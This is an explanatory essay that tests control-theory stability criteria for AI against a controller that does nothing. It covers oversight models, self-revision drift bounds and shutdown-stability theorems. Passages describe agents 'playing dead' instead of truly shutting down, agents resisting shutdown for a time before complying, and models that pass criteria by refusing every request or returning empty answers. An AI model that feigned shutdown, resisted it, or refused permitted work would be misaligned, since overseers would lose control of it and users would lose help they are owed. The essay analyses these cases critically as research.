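# Stability criteria and the intended safety of controlled AI systems

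## What stability criteria say

Control theory studies how to steer a system by feedback, which means repeatedly measuring what the system is doing, comparing that with what one wants, and correcting the difference. A stability criterion is a condition on how the steered system behaves over time. It may require the system to return to a set point after a disturbance, to stay inside a region that someone has marked as safe, or to stop drifting. Much of the mathematics goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. According to *Stability of Nonlinear Systems* (2024), in the Encyclopedia of RF and Microwave Engineering, Lyapunov's ideas still guide virtually all basic research on the stability of dynamical systems, and controller design also depends on them. Some researchers now want such criteria for AI systems.

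A delivery robot works in a long corridor with its charging dock at one end, a customer's door 40 metres along, and a staircase going down at 50 metres. An engineer correctly proves that the robot is stable. From anywhere in the corridor it heads back to the dock, and it never goes over the stairs. But it also never delivers a parcel, because it sits in its dock all day. A correct proof can leave the owner with a useless robot because of how stability is defined.

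### The system and its rest states

The state x of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. The robot's state is a single number, its distance from the dock in metres. The controller is whatever chooses the system's actions based on its observations, such as the policy of a learned agent. The robot's controller observes x and sets a velocity u, in metres per minute.

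Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write such a system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the state moves without any action and g how strongly the action moves it. Once the controller is fixed, u = k(x), and the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x). This is the closed loop. It has no free input left, and stability criteria are conditions on it. The robot does not roll by itself and goes at the speed it commands, so f = 0, g = 1 and dx/dt = u. The engineer chose u = −x, which makes the closed loop

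dx/dt = −x.

The robot leaves the customer's door at 40 metres a minute, a slow walking pace, and slows down as it approaches home. The exact solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−t).

An equilibrium, or rest state, is a state x_e at which the right-hand side of the closed-loop equation is zero. Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) gives an equivalent definition, that staying at x_e forever is a possible trajectory of the system. For dx/dt = −x, the only equilibrium is x = 0, the dock.

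### Five conditions on behaviour over time

Boundedness is the weakest. A trajectory is bounded if there is a number M with

‖x(t)‖ ≤ M for all t ≥ 0.

This means the system's state does not grow without limit. The bound M may be very large and may depend on the starting point. The robot never gets farther from the dock than it was at the start, so M = |x(0)| works.

Lyapunov stability concerns a particular equilibrium. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

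‖x(0) − x_e‖ < δ implies ‖x(t) − x_e‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0.

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if a system that starts close enough to it stays close. UTSA's *Lyapunov Stability Analysis 1* (2017) presents this as a game. An adversary picks a region of radius ε around the equilibrium, and the engineer has to find a region of radius δ from which the system never leaves the adversary's region. For the robot, δ = ε always works. The lecture calls this property weak because the state only has to stay near the equilibrium and may never reach it.

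Asymptotic stability adds the arrival. In the definition that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, the equilibrium must be Lyapunov stable, and there must also be some δ₂ > 0 such that

‖x(0) − x_e‖ < δ₂ implies x(t) → x_e as t → ∞.

A system can converge to its rest state without being stable. Suppose a machine moves around a circular track with angle θ and dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. It converges to its rest state at θ = 0 from everywhere on the track, but if it starts slightly past that point, it travels around the circle before returning. Textbooks differ on whether asymptotic stability requires stability as well as convergence (the Stanford notes require only convergence), so anyone who reads "asymptotically stable" in a specification should check which definition it uses.

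The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it:

B(x_e) = {x(0) : x(t) → x_e as t → ∞}.

For dx/dt = −x, the basin is the whole line. Adding a cubic term to get dx/dt = −x + x³ leaves the equilibrium at 0 asymptotically stable but shrinks its basin to the interval between −1 and 1. If the system starts at exactly 1, it stays there, and if it starts above 1, it grows without bound. Showing that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable, without finding its basin, therefore doesn't establish how large a push the system can recover from.

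Forward invariance needs no equilibrium at all. A set C is forward invariant if

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

Ames and colleagues define a system as "safe with respect to C" if it never leaves the set C after starting inside it. The system can move freely within C. For the robot, C is the stretch of corridor up to the stairs, x ≤ 50.

### How a proof works

For dx/dt = −x, one can solve the equation and determine stability from the solution. Most systems can't be solved this way, so Lyapunov's method uses an auxiliary function V that behaves like energy. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, states the theorem for an equilibrium at 0. V must satisfy V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else nearby. If dV/dt ≤ 0 along every trajectory, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. If dV/dt < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable.

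The reason is geometric. The surfaces on which V is constant enclose the equilibrium like contour lines round the bottom of a bowl. When the adversary picks a radius ε, the engineer picks a contour V = c that lies wholly inside it, and then a δ small enough that every state within δ of the equilibrium has V below c. As V never rises, a trajectory that starts there never crosses the contour. For the robot, V = x² works. By the chain rule

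dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (−x) = −2x²,

which is negative everywhere but at the dock. The dock is asymptotically stable, and the argument never used the solution e^(−t).

A barrier function h does the corresponding job for forward invariance. The designer chooses h so that the safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, with h = 0 on its edge. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge, C is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every edge point. A system on the edge must not be moving outwards. The condition that Ames and colleagues use covers the interior as well:

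dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge this is Nagumo's condition again. Inside the set h may fall, so the system may approach the edge, but the closer it comes the more slowly it must go.

For the stairs, let h = 50 − x and α(h) = h. Under the engineer's controller, dh/dt = −dx/dt = x, so the condition becomes x ≥ −(50 − x), that is, x ≥ x − 50. This holds at every x, so the robot never passes the 50-metre mark.

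The same inequality also limits what other controllers may do. Since dh/dt = −u, it becomes u ≤ 50 − x. The robot may therefore drive outwards at up to 20 metres a minute when it is at 30 metres, at up to 1 metre a minute at 49 metres, and not at all at 50. A safety filter is a component that changes or blocks proposed actions to keep the system in its safe set. It can enforce this limit at each instant by choosing the permitted u nearest to the proposed one. For example, if the proposed speed at 45 metres is 30 metres a minute, the filter reduces it to 5. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, using a Lyapunov function for the driving objective and a barrier function for the limits. Such filters can also create unwanted stable rest states, which are the subject of *Control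 Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020).

Two theorems make the barrier condition attractive. Any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys it keeps C invariant, and also draws the system back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it outside. Conversely, if some controller keeps a closed and bounded C invariant, then h satisfies the condition on C for some α. A Lyapunov condition is much more restrictive. A controller that never lets V = x² rise can never let the robot move farther from the dock, because every smaller interval round the dock becomes invariant too. Ames and colleagues reject Lyapunov conditions as a test of safety for this reason. The barrier condition allows the trip to the customer's door but does not require it, so a robot that never moves also passes, with h staying at 50.

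### The equilibrium and the safe set come from outside

All of these definitions except boundedness contain a symbol that someone must specify beforehand, x_e in three of them and C in the last. None includes a condition on whether that choice is good.

Textbooks conventionally place the equilibrium at the origin, as the MIT OpenCourseWare text does, because a shift of coordinates can always put it there. The shift is mathematically harmless, but it hides the equilibrium's actual location, which is what the robot's owner cares about. If u = −(x − 40) replaces the engineer's controller, the robot drives to the customer's door and stops. Setting z = x − 40 gives the closed loop dz/dt = −z, with V = z² as its Lyapunov function, so the stability proof is the same as for the robot in its dock. The same proof also works for u = −(x − 60), which steers the robot to a point ten metres beyond the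 top of the stairs. The barrier function does rule out this last controller, but only because somebody wrote the position of the stairs, 50, into h.

Whether a system counts as safe also depends on the safe set someone chooses. Suppose the building's manager wants the charging bay kept clear and specifies h = x − 1, so that the robot must stay at least one metre from the dock. Under the engineer's controller, dh/dt = −x, which equals −1 at the edge of the set, so the robot leaves it. The robot previously classed as safe is now unsafe, even though its motion has not changed.

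Ames and colleagues class invariance as a safety property (something bad never happens) and asymptotic stability as a liveness property (something good eventually happens), because the system eventually reaches its equilibrium. That reasoning shows that the system gets there, but not whether the equilibrium, which for the robot's owner is the dock, is any good.

Control engineers know this, and it does little harm in their usual work. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces Lyapunov analysis as an alternative to optimal control, which is hard for nonlinear systems. Often, any controller guaranteed to accomplish the specified task would be good enough. An autopilot's task is to hold a heading, and the heading is the set point. For an AI system that has to be helpful or run a warehouse, most of the difficulty is in specifying the set point.

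### Why researchers want such criteria for AI

A test covers the cases that somebody tried. A stability proof covers all later time and, in its stronger forms, a whole class of disturbances. The standard strong form is input-to-state stability, which Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, state as

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖d‖).

Here d is the disturbance, the β term fades with time, and the γ term grows with the largest disturbance so far. If people in the corridor jostle the robot by up to 2 metres a minute, its closed loop is dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 2, so |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t) + 2. The robot eventually stays within about two metres of its dock, however people push it within that limit.

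Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants guarantees of this type at the centre of alignment research, the work on making AI systems do what people intend. He objects that red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and empirical safety evaluations give evidence under particular conditions but no proof beyond them, whereas control theory includes models of uncertainty and of adversaries. He uses training as an example. The state is the model's vector of weights w, the control input is the optimiser's update u, and random noise ξ enters at each step: w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t). The goal is to keep a behavioural score y, which he assumes is a linear function of the weights plus noise, close to a target y*. Standard methods then give the best update rule and the best estimate of the hidden weights.

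Perrier rightly calls this a toy model. He first addresses the objection that classical methods may be hopeless for large models, which have billions of parameters and behave in strongly nonlinear ways. He answers that stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. He may be right, but his worked example is linear, so it does little to support this answer.

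Perrier's answer to a second objection is more relevant to the robot. Critics cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Perrier replies that minimax and game-theoretic methods can account for attempts to game a specification. Those methods protect a stated objective against a wrong model or a hostile opponent, but they do not determine what the objective should be. In the corridor example, the controller does exactly what the engineer asked, without gaming the specification. Perrier's own example of a target is a toxicity score below some threshold, which a model could meet by returning an empty answer to every request.

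Some alignment researchers also argue that getting a system's values right at the start can't be enough if the system keeps learning after release or helps build its successors, because small errors can compound with each later change. With feedback, developers repeatedly measure how far the system has moved and correct it, so the starting point only has to be good enough for the corrections to work. There is some reason for optimism, since simple controllers often manage complicated processes using a rough model. The scheme needs sensors for misalignment, such as behavioural evaluations or tools that inspect a model's internals, and an actuator, such as further training, that reliably moves the system in the intended direction. It also needs delays short enough for correction to keep up, perhaps achieved by pausing between rounds of improvement. Finally, it needs a set point and a way to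 measure distance from it. This seems a fair case for feedback over a single perfect launch, but it doesn't help developers choose the right set point, and a good feedback loop will also hold a system at a bad one.

Du and Chan survey how far the mathematics has got with current models. They write that language models have no native stability properties, and they recommend keeping the model out of the fast control loop. The model sets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof keeps the machine stable. The model's mistakes then count as a disturbance. If θ* is the ideal setting and the model proposes θ = θ* + δ, a bound on the error δ gives a bound on how far the machine strays. Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template,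 too, measures error from θ*, so someone must already have that ideal setting in mind. If the model sends a robot to the wrong door, the controller keeps the robot stable at that door.

### Two meanings of "stability"

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, find that "stability" in AI research has mainly meant invariance to dataset shift, meaning that a model keeps working when its data differ from the data it learned from. In control engineering, stability is a property of dynamic systems, whose present behaviour depends on their past. A camera model that still recognises the staircase in winter light is stable in the machine-learning sense, while the robot's return to the dock after a push is stability in Lyapunov's sense. A system can have one kind of stability without the other, and evidence for one is not evidence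 for the other.

Ullrich and colleagues also try to extend the control-theory meaning of stability to AI systems with an internal memory. Let P(t) be the system's input-output relationship at step t, given by the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs. Let D(t) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(t) and P(t−1), which measures how much the two distributions differ. Their criterion is that D(t+1) ≤ D(t) except when outside circumstances change. They model it on the discrete-time Lyapunov condition that V must not increase.

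D is less like V than it appears, because V is defined relative to a fixed equilibrium, whereas D compares the system only with itself one step earlier. If a system's output follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that rises by c at every step, D is c²/2 each time. D never increases, so the system meets the criterion even though its output drifts without limit. A system that gives the same answer to every input, whatever its memory holds, also meets the criterion, because its D is always 0.

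## Testing a criterion with a controller that does nothing

A system with constant output meets the criterion of Ullrich and colleagues, and a parked robot meets the barrier condition for the stairs. Anyone who writes or judges a stability criterion can test for such cases with an inert controller, one that takes no action, or always the same empty action, whatever it observes. If the criterion still holds, meeting it is no evidence that a controller does anything useful.

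For a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the test sets u = 0. The closed loop becomes dx/dt = f(x), and the definitions of stability apply to it as they do to any other closed loop. It is harder to decide beforehand which action counts as doing nothing. For the delivery robot it is a velocity of zero, and for a model in training it is an update that leaves the weights unchanged. A chatbot has at least two candidates, a blank reply and the same refusal to every user. An agent that can switch itself off can also stay idle with the power on, and a criterion may treat those two cases differently.

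### Three systems that should stay at 1

Suppose an engineer looks after three systems and has to hold the state x at 1 in each.

- A sealed water tank. The level is x metres and a pump adds or removes water at the rate u, so dx/dt = u.
- A leaking tank. Water also runs out in proportion to the level, so dx/dt = −x + u.
- A pond with x tonnes of algae, which grow in proportion to the amount already there. The engineer can restock (positive u) or harvest (negative u), so dx/dt = x + u.

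Each system has a controller that makes x converge to 1 from any starting value: u = 1 − x for the sealed tank, u = 1 for the leaking tank and u = 1 − 2x for the pond. All three give the closed loop dx/dt = −(x − 1). The leaking tank's controller ignores its observations, but it isn't inert, because it keeps the pump running.

A controller that does nothing sets u = 0, so in the sealed tank dx/dt = 0 and the level stays constant. Every point is therefore a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, and every set of levels is forward invariant. A tank that starts at 0.2 metres meets both criteria but stays 0.8 metres below the intended level.

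The level in the leaking tank is x(t) = x(0)e^(−t), so a level of 1 metre falls to 0.37 metres after one unit of time and to less than 0.01 metres after five. The level converges exponentially to 0 from every starting point. This is an excellent stability result by the usual standards of control theory, even though it means the tank empties.

In the pond, by contrast, x(t) = x(0)e^t, so one tonne of algae becomes two after 0.69 units of time and more than a hundred after five. The only equilibrium, x = 0, is unstable because any amount of algae above zero keeps growing.

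| Criterion, with u = 0 | Sealed tank, dx/dt = u | Leaking tank, dx/dt = −x + u | Pond, dx/dt = x + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory is bounded | met | met | not met |
| Some equilibrium is Lyapunov stable | met, at every point | met, at 0 | not met |
| Some equilibrium is asymptotically stable | not met | met, at 0 | not met |
| The set from 0 to 2 is forward invariant | met | met | not met |
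| The set from 0.5 to 1.5 is forward invariant | met | not met | not met |
| x = 1 is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium | met | not met | not met |
| x = 1 is an asymptotically stable equilibrium | not met | not met | not met |

The inert controller fails in all three systems only when the criterion specifies the right state and requires the system to converge to it. If the criterion specifies the right state but requires only Lyapunov stability, the inert controller still passes on the sealed tank. The result also depends on the safe set. The leaking tank can drain completely without leaving the set from 0 to 2, but a controller has to run the pump to keep it between 0.5 and 1.5.

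Disturbances make the test stricter. If rain adds water to the sealed tank at a constant rate of 0.1, then dx/dt = 0.1 and the level rises by a metre every ten units of time. The sealed tank with u = 0 therefore fails input-to-state stability, the criterion that limits how far disturbances can push a system. The leaking tank still passes, and its level settles at 0.1 instead of 0.

A controller that does nothing passes only if the uncontrolled system is already stable in the sense the criterion requires. Setting u = 0 leaves only f in the equation, so the result depends on the tank or the pond, not on the merits of any controller. Control engineers often work with systems like the pond, such as a robot balancing on two wheels, where the controller has to act to achieve stability. A chatbot that nobody prompts, or a warehouse robot with its motors off, is closer to the sealed tank. A criterion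 that is hard to meet for the balancing robot can therefore be trivial to meet for the chatbot.

A criterion that rejects the inert controller is not necessarily a good one. In the pond, the controller u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x, which is asymptotically stable at 0. This controller continually observes the pond and acts on what it observes, but it kills all the algae. Detecting this problem requires searching for every state in which the controlled system can come to rest.

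### When stopping is the right answer

A controller that does nothing should sometimes pass the criterion. Engineers design many machines to enter a harmless, fail-safe state when control is lost. In a lift, springs apply the brakes and an electric current holds them off, so a power cut stops the car. The designers have in effect changed the system's dynamics, f, so that it goes to a good rest state without a controller.

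An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip makes a minimal-risk stop, in which it slows down, leaves the traffic lane if it can, and comes to rest. Once safely parked, it needs no further action, like the sealed tank, so an inert controller is enough. Making the stop requires a working controller. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, and the controller has to steer throughout. Where the car stops also matters, because a car at rest on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a tunnel is in a stable but dangerous state.

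An aircraft in flight has no such state nearby, because it must descend and land before it can rest harmlessly. A well-trimmed airliner may hold its course for a while with nobody touching the controls, but it can't stay up when the fuel runs out. Some fighter aircraft diverge within seconds without active control, as the pond does. A specification that accepts "stop acting" as a safe response to every fault would be reasonable for the lift, but it would allow the aircraft to crash.

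Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, offer a way to write this difference down. They study agents that do not resist shutdown, and they let the designer choose which states count as safe, noting that the designer can include only those in which the agent has shut down harmlessly. For the car, the list would include the hard shoulder but not the tunnel. Software needs such a list too, because a payment agent that halts after taking money from one account and before adding it to another leaves its customer worse off than if it had never started.

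### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar case for more than a decade. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, perception and action both serve to minimise surprise, defined as −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the sensory input s. Critics object that an organism could do this best by staying in a dark, silent room forever. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since repeated it in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, saying that staying in the dark would reduce surprise very well but leads nowhere biologically.

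Suppose an animal outdoors meets eight kinds of scene equally often. If it expects each with probability 1/8, its surprise is log₂ 8 = 3 bits at each moment. In the dark room it meets only one kind of input. If it has learned to expect that input with certainty, its surprise is 0 bits, so the room is the better choice when the criterion is to minimize surprise.

The defenders reply that this misreads the word "surprise". *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the sensory states by themselves, from H[S|m], the long-run surprise given a particular model m. The animal's model includes expectations about the kind of life the animal leads. Some are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration, and others come from experience. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over the eight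 outdoor scenes. Each moment in the dark room then has a surprise of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, compared with about 3.0 bits outdoors, so the animal leaves.

This is a good defence of the theory, but it means that minimising surprise does not by itself determine what an agent does. If the model gives darkness a probability of 0.9, the room carries only 0.15 bits of surprise and each outdoor scene about 6.3, so the same rule keeps the animal inside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) remarks that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in a dark room, although a human would not. More generally, it explains that minimising free energy amounts to fitting the model to the world if the agent has no preferences, and to reaching preferred states if the agent's expectations include preferences.

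The model therefore specifies the purpose, just as x_e specified the robot's destination. Natural selection gives animals suitable expectations, but an engineer who built a machine on this principle would have to write the expectations down, and could mistakenly write ones suited to a bat. The dispute has not ended. Sun and Firestone restated the problem in 2020, and Seth (2020) was among those who replied.

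### An inert overseer and inert agents

The test can apply to published stability criteria for AI at two levels, because an overseer steers the AI agents and the agents act on the world. Either the overseer or the agents can be the controller that does nothing.

Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, models a population of AI agents whose goals can change. Each agent has a goal k_a, a list of weights on the things it might pursue, and a share w_a of the population's resources, such as computing time. The controlled quantity is the mean goal k, which counts each agent according to its share. An overseer pulls every agent's goal towards a target k* at a rate γ. At the same time, agents whose goals pay better gain resources, and this shifts the mean towards whatever pays. Together the two forces give

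dk/dt = −γ(k − k*) + Vg.

Here g measures how steeply resource growth rises as the goal changes, and V is the variance of the goals across the population, not a Lyapunov function. An agent with goal k_a grows faster than average by g(k_a − k). These differences in growth move the mean goal k at the rate Σ w_a g(k_a − k)k_a = Vg, which is the last term.

The population comes to rest at k* + Vg/γ, which is 0.1 above the target k* when γ = 2, V = 0.5 and g = 0.4. The deviation from this rest state, z = k − k* − 0.1, satisfies dz/dt = −2z, which differs from the robot's equation only in the rate of convergence. The rest state is therefore asymptotically stable, and k* does not appear in the equation for z.

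An overseer that does nothing fails this criterion, because with γ = 0 the mean goal drifts by 0.2 per unit of time and never settles. However, a population of agents that do nothing can pass it. The population settles at 1.1 when the target is a weight of 1 on delivering parcels, and at 0.1 when the target is a weight of 0 on everything. The error is 0.1 in both cases, and the same proof covers both. If every agent holds the do-nothing goal exactly, V is zero and the error disappears. Qian measures value as Σ k_i ln e_i, where k_i is the weight on purpose i and e_i is the amount of resource that an agent spends on it. When every weight is zero, the sum is zero whatever the agent does, so no action is better than doing nothing.

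Qian acknowledges this gap. Beliefs have an external target in the truth, and prices have one in the balance of supply and demand, but goals have none, so k* has to come from outside. Qian also concedes that the stability mathematics is textbook control theory. The practical advice, which is useful whether the target is good or bad, is to change the incentives before adding oversight, since doubling γ to 4 only halves the error, while bringing g to zero removes it.

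There is little evidence for the formula. Qian tried to test it on populations of Claude Opus 4.8 agents, but in 72 runs the agents' goals never stayed as spread out as the formula assumes, and Qian now claims only that it is mathematically valid. The runs also gave a reason for caution about the case V = 0, where all agents have the same goal. The formula gives such a population an error of zero at rest, but agents that agree may still have settled on the wrong goal. In an exploratory observation near the boundary between two outcomes, raising γ had no effect, while lowering g brought every run to the target.

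The economic model of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treats alignment as something that people have to maintain. Alignment τ runs from 0 to 1 and follows

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm.

T is the human time that goes into steering and checking AI agents, and η sets how fast alignment decays without it. The gap Δm starts from the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people and subtracts the share whose results people can afford to check. If the difference is negative, the equation uses zero. Alignment settles at

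τ* = T/(T + ηΔm).

With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, an oversight effort of T = 0.1 holds alignment at 0.2, and T = 0.5 holds it at about 0.56.

An inert overseer again fails, because alignment decays exponentially towards zero if T is zero and the gap is positive. Agents without any computing power can't automate any tasks, so the gap is zero and τ* = T/T = 1. In the model, these useless agents therefore count as perfectly aligned if somebody spends any time supervising them. If nobody does, dτ/dt is zero and alignment stays at its initial value, like the water in the sealed tank.

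The gap can also be zero when agents do work that nobody can afford to check, which is worse than idleness. Suppose agents can do half of all tasks cheaply and people can afford to check only the other half. The two shares cancel, so alignment still settles at 1. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from automated tasks that nobody can afford to check, and they use the net gap as an approximation for economies in which more tasks are automated than people can afford to check. A specification based on their formula should use the unchecked share itself. In this example that share is 0.5, so alignment would settle at T/(T + 0.5η). This correction does not address idle agents, because their unchecked share is also zero.

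### Criteria that reward staying the same or switching off

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) set limits for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers, a modest form of recursive self-improvement. After each cycle, they compare the new answer with the original and compute a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of the changes in meaning (weight 0.38), statistical distribution of the outputs (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The index must stay below a threshold, 0.44 in their experiments. The answers must also meet a list of explicit constraints, and the estimated risk of losing earlier gains must stay low.

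A model that returns its first answer in every cycle has a drift of 0. Its quality never rises, so it has no gains to lose. It also triggers one of the stopping rules, which ends a run and counts it as converged when quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row. The constraints are harder to satisfy because they apply to the answer itself, so a first answer that breaks one will break it in every cycle. But for the coding tasks, Sahoo and colleagues list constraints on valid syntax, imports and hard-coded results, and an empty file satisfies all three because it is valid Python with no imports or hard-coded results.

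Improvements also count as drift under the index. Correcting a wrong program changes its text, and an answer that doubles in length receives the maximum score for change on the length feature. A bound on drift therefore limits improvement as well as harm. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if the starting model is already misaligned, the bound helps keep it misaligned.

They add a measure of capability to balance this, the gain in quality divided by the drift:

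CAR = (Q_c − Q_0)/GDI_c,

where Q_0 is the quality of the first answer and Q_c the quality after cycle c. For a model that never changes, this is 0/0. The paper recommends adding a small number to the denominator when drift is near zero, and with that repair the unchanging model scores 0. So the capability measure does catch the inert case, at least as defined.

The model that Sahoo and colleagues ran was not inert. Over 189 tasks, quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on code, from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 on truthfulness, with a mean drift between 0.32 and 0.35. The published ratios, however, are hard to reconcile with the definition. On truthfulness, the gain of 0.026 divided by the mean drift of 0.354 is about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.60. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but a difference this large needs an explanation. Until there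 is one, the raw quality gains are a better guide than the ratio to whether a model improved or stayed the same.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna study shutdown. In their model, an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn it rewards. Some states form a safe set that the agent can't leave once it has entered, for example the state of being switched off. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible reaches the safe set in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches the safe set in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state resembles the safe ones too closely. "Stability" here means that a property of the agent's behaviour persists when its environment changes slightly, not that the behaviour converges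 over time.

An agent that shuts down immediately satisfies the stability criterion. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step it keeps working and nothing once it is off. Near-optimal policies then shut down almost immediately, and the theorem guarantees that they will do nearly the same in a similar environment. Gunter and colleagues discuss an earlier construction of this kind and describe the resulting agent as fairly safe but "not very useful". They also mention it as a possible starting point for their guarantee because it is known to be safe.

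An agent that sits idle without shutting down fails the criterion because it never enters the safe set. Gunter and colleagues describe a state for "playing dead", which looks almost exactly like shutdown but which the agent can leave later. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can replace true shutdown with such a state, and afterwards no near-optimal policy ever really shuts down. The theorem therefore needs its proviso about states that resemble the safe ones. A do-nothing test of a shutdown criterion should include both an agent that is off and an agent that is waiting.

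The definition also allows an agent to run for a very long time before it shuts down. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at every step, it runs for a million steps on average, and the environment is safe with N = 1,000,000 whatever the agent does in those steps. Gunter and colleagues list this among their caveats, and add that an agent may resist shutdown for a time before it complies. Their condition therefore admits both an agent that never does any work and one that does harm for a long time and then stops.

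### Stability beside a performance goal

Defenders of such criteria can reply that stability is meant to be only part of the specification. The engineer states what the system should achieve and adds stability as a constraint. A controller that does nothing then meets the constraint but fails the goal, as it should. This fairly describes ordinary control engineering. The 2016 cruise-control design, for instance, combines a driving objective with a barrier for safety. The reply fits some of the four AI proposals better than others.

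It works best for Catalini and colleagues. In their model the loss from unchecked and misaligned work is

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where s is the share of the agents' work that people can verify and L is the amount of AI labour in use. With L = 0 there is no loss, but there is no contribution from AI to output either, and welfare in the model depends on what people can consume. They also propose a ceiling on deployment, which follows from setting a maximum for X. If that maximum is 1, alignment is 0.8 and people can verify half the work, the ceiling on L is 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. Deploying nothing respects the ceiling, and it is the welfare function that gives a reason to deploy more. The performance goal is explicit and separate from alignment, so the perfect score of an idle agent does little harm as long as nobody quotes it alone.

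Sahoo and colleagues measure performance, but none of their three requirements sets a minimum gain. They describe a "purely conservative" approach that would show almost no drift and almost no improvement, and they present their own framework as a middle way. Yet when the capability ratio is low, they advise stopping or going back to an earlier version, and either step would leave an unchanged model as it was. A liveness requirement (something good must eventually happen) would close the gap, for example that quality must rise by at least 0.05 within twenty cycles. The inert model would fail this requirement, and so would the average result on truthfulness, where the gain was 0.026, which suggests that the requirement would also constrain models that do change.

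Gunter and colleagues can account for performance in only one half of their paper, which studies near-optimal policies. A reward function defines what counts as optimal, and a designer can choose one that rewards useful work. But the theorem applies to any reward function, including one that rewards switching off. The other half studies agents with a fixed policy, such as those built on language models, and uses no reward function. It defines safety as the probability that the agent eventually reaches the safe set, which is 1 for a model that always shuts down immediately.

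Qian's alignment theorem does not rule out an agent that does nothing. Elsewhere in the paper, performance is the rate at which an agent turns resources into progress, and an idle agent makes none. But in the theorem, growth appears only through g, as the pull that moves the population away from its target. The theorem specifies what the agents should do only through k*, which the overseer may set to zero.

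## Finding every state in which the controlled system can come to rest

Even if a specification gives the right state and requires convergence to it, the system can settle somewhere else. A proof of asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from starting points near the intended equilibrium. The second check is therefore to find every equilibrium of the closed loop and determine which ones are stable.

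The states in which the controlled system can come to rest are all the solutions of dx/dt = 0 for the closed loop. The closed-loop equations need to include everything that can change the action, such as safety filters, speed limits and heaters of limited power. The next step is to check what happens after a small push away from each equilibrium. Near an equilibrium, a small deviation z approximately follows dz/dt = Jz, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) gives the rate at which each component of dx/dt changes with each component of the state x. The eigenvalues of J are growth rates along particular directions. If they all have negative real parts, every small deviation dies out and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If some real parts are negative and others positive, the equilibrium is a saddle. A system can approach a saddle along certain exact paths, but almost any disturbance then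 sends it away.

A safety filter needs this check even though it makes the smallest possible change to a controller that already has a stability proof.

### How a safety filter works

Suppose a robot moves in the plane with dx/dt = u. Its goal is the origin, and a round pillar of radius 1 stands with its centre at (0, 3). The engineer begins with a nominal controller, designed as if the pillar weren't there:

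k(x) = (−x₁, −x₂).

This drives the robot straight towards the goal from anywhere, slowing down as it arrives.

The engineer then describes the pillar with a barrier function,

h(x) = x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² − 1,

which is zero on the pillar's edge and positive outside it. The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) becomes ∇h · u ≥ −α(h), where the gradient ∇h = (2x₁, 2(x₂ − 3)) points directly away from the pillar's centre. This limits how fast the robot may approach the pillar and puts no limit on moving sideways or away.

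At every instant the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. It has an explicit solution. Let η = ∇h · k + α(h). If η ≥ 0, the nominal action already meets the constraint and passes through unchanged. If η < 0, the filter sends

u = k − η∇h/‖∇h‖²,

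which removes just enough of the motion towards the pillar and keeps all of the sideways motion.

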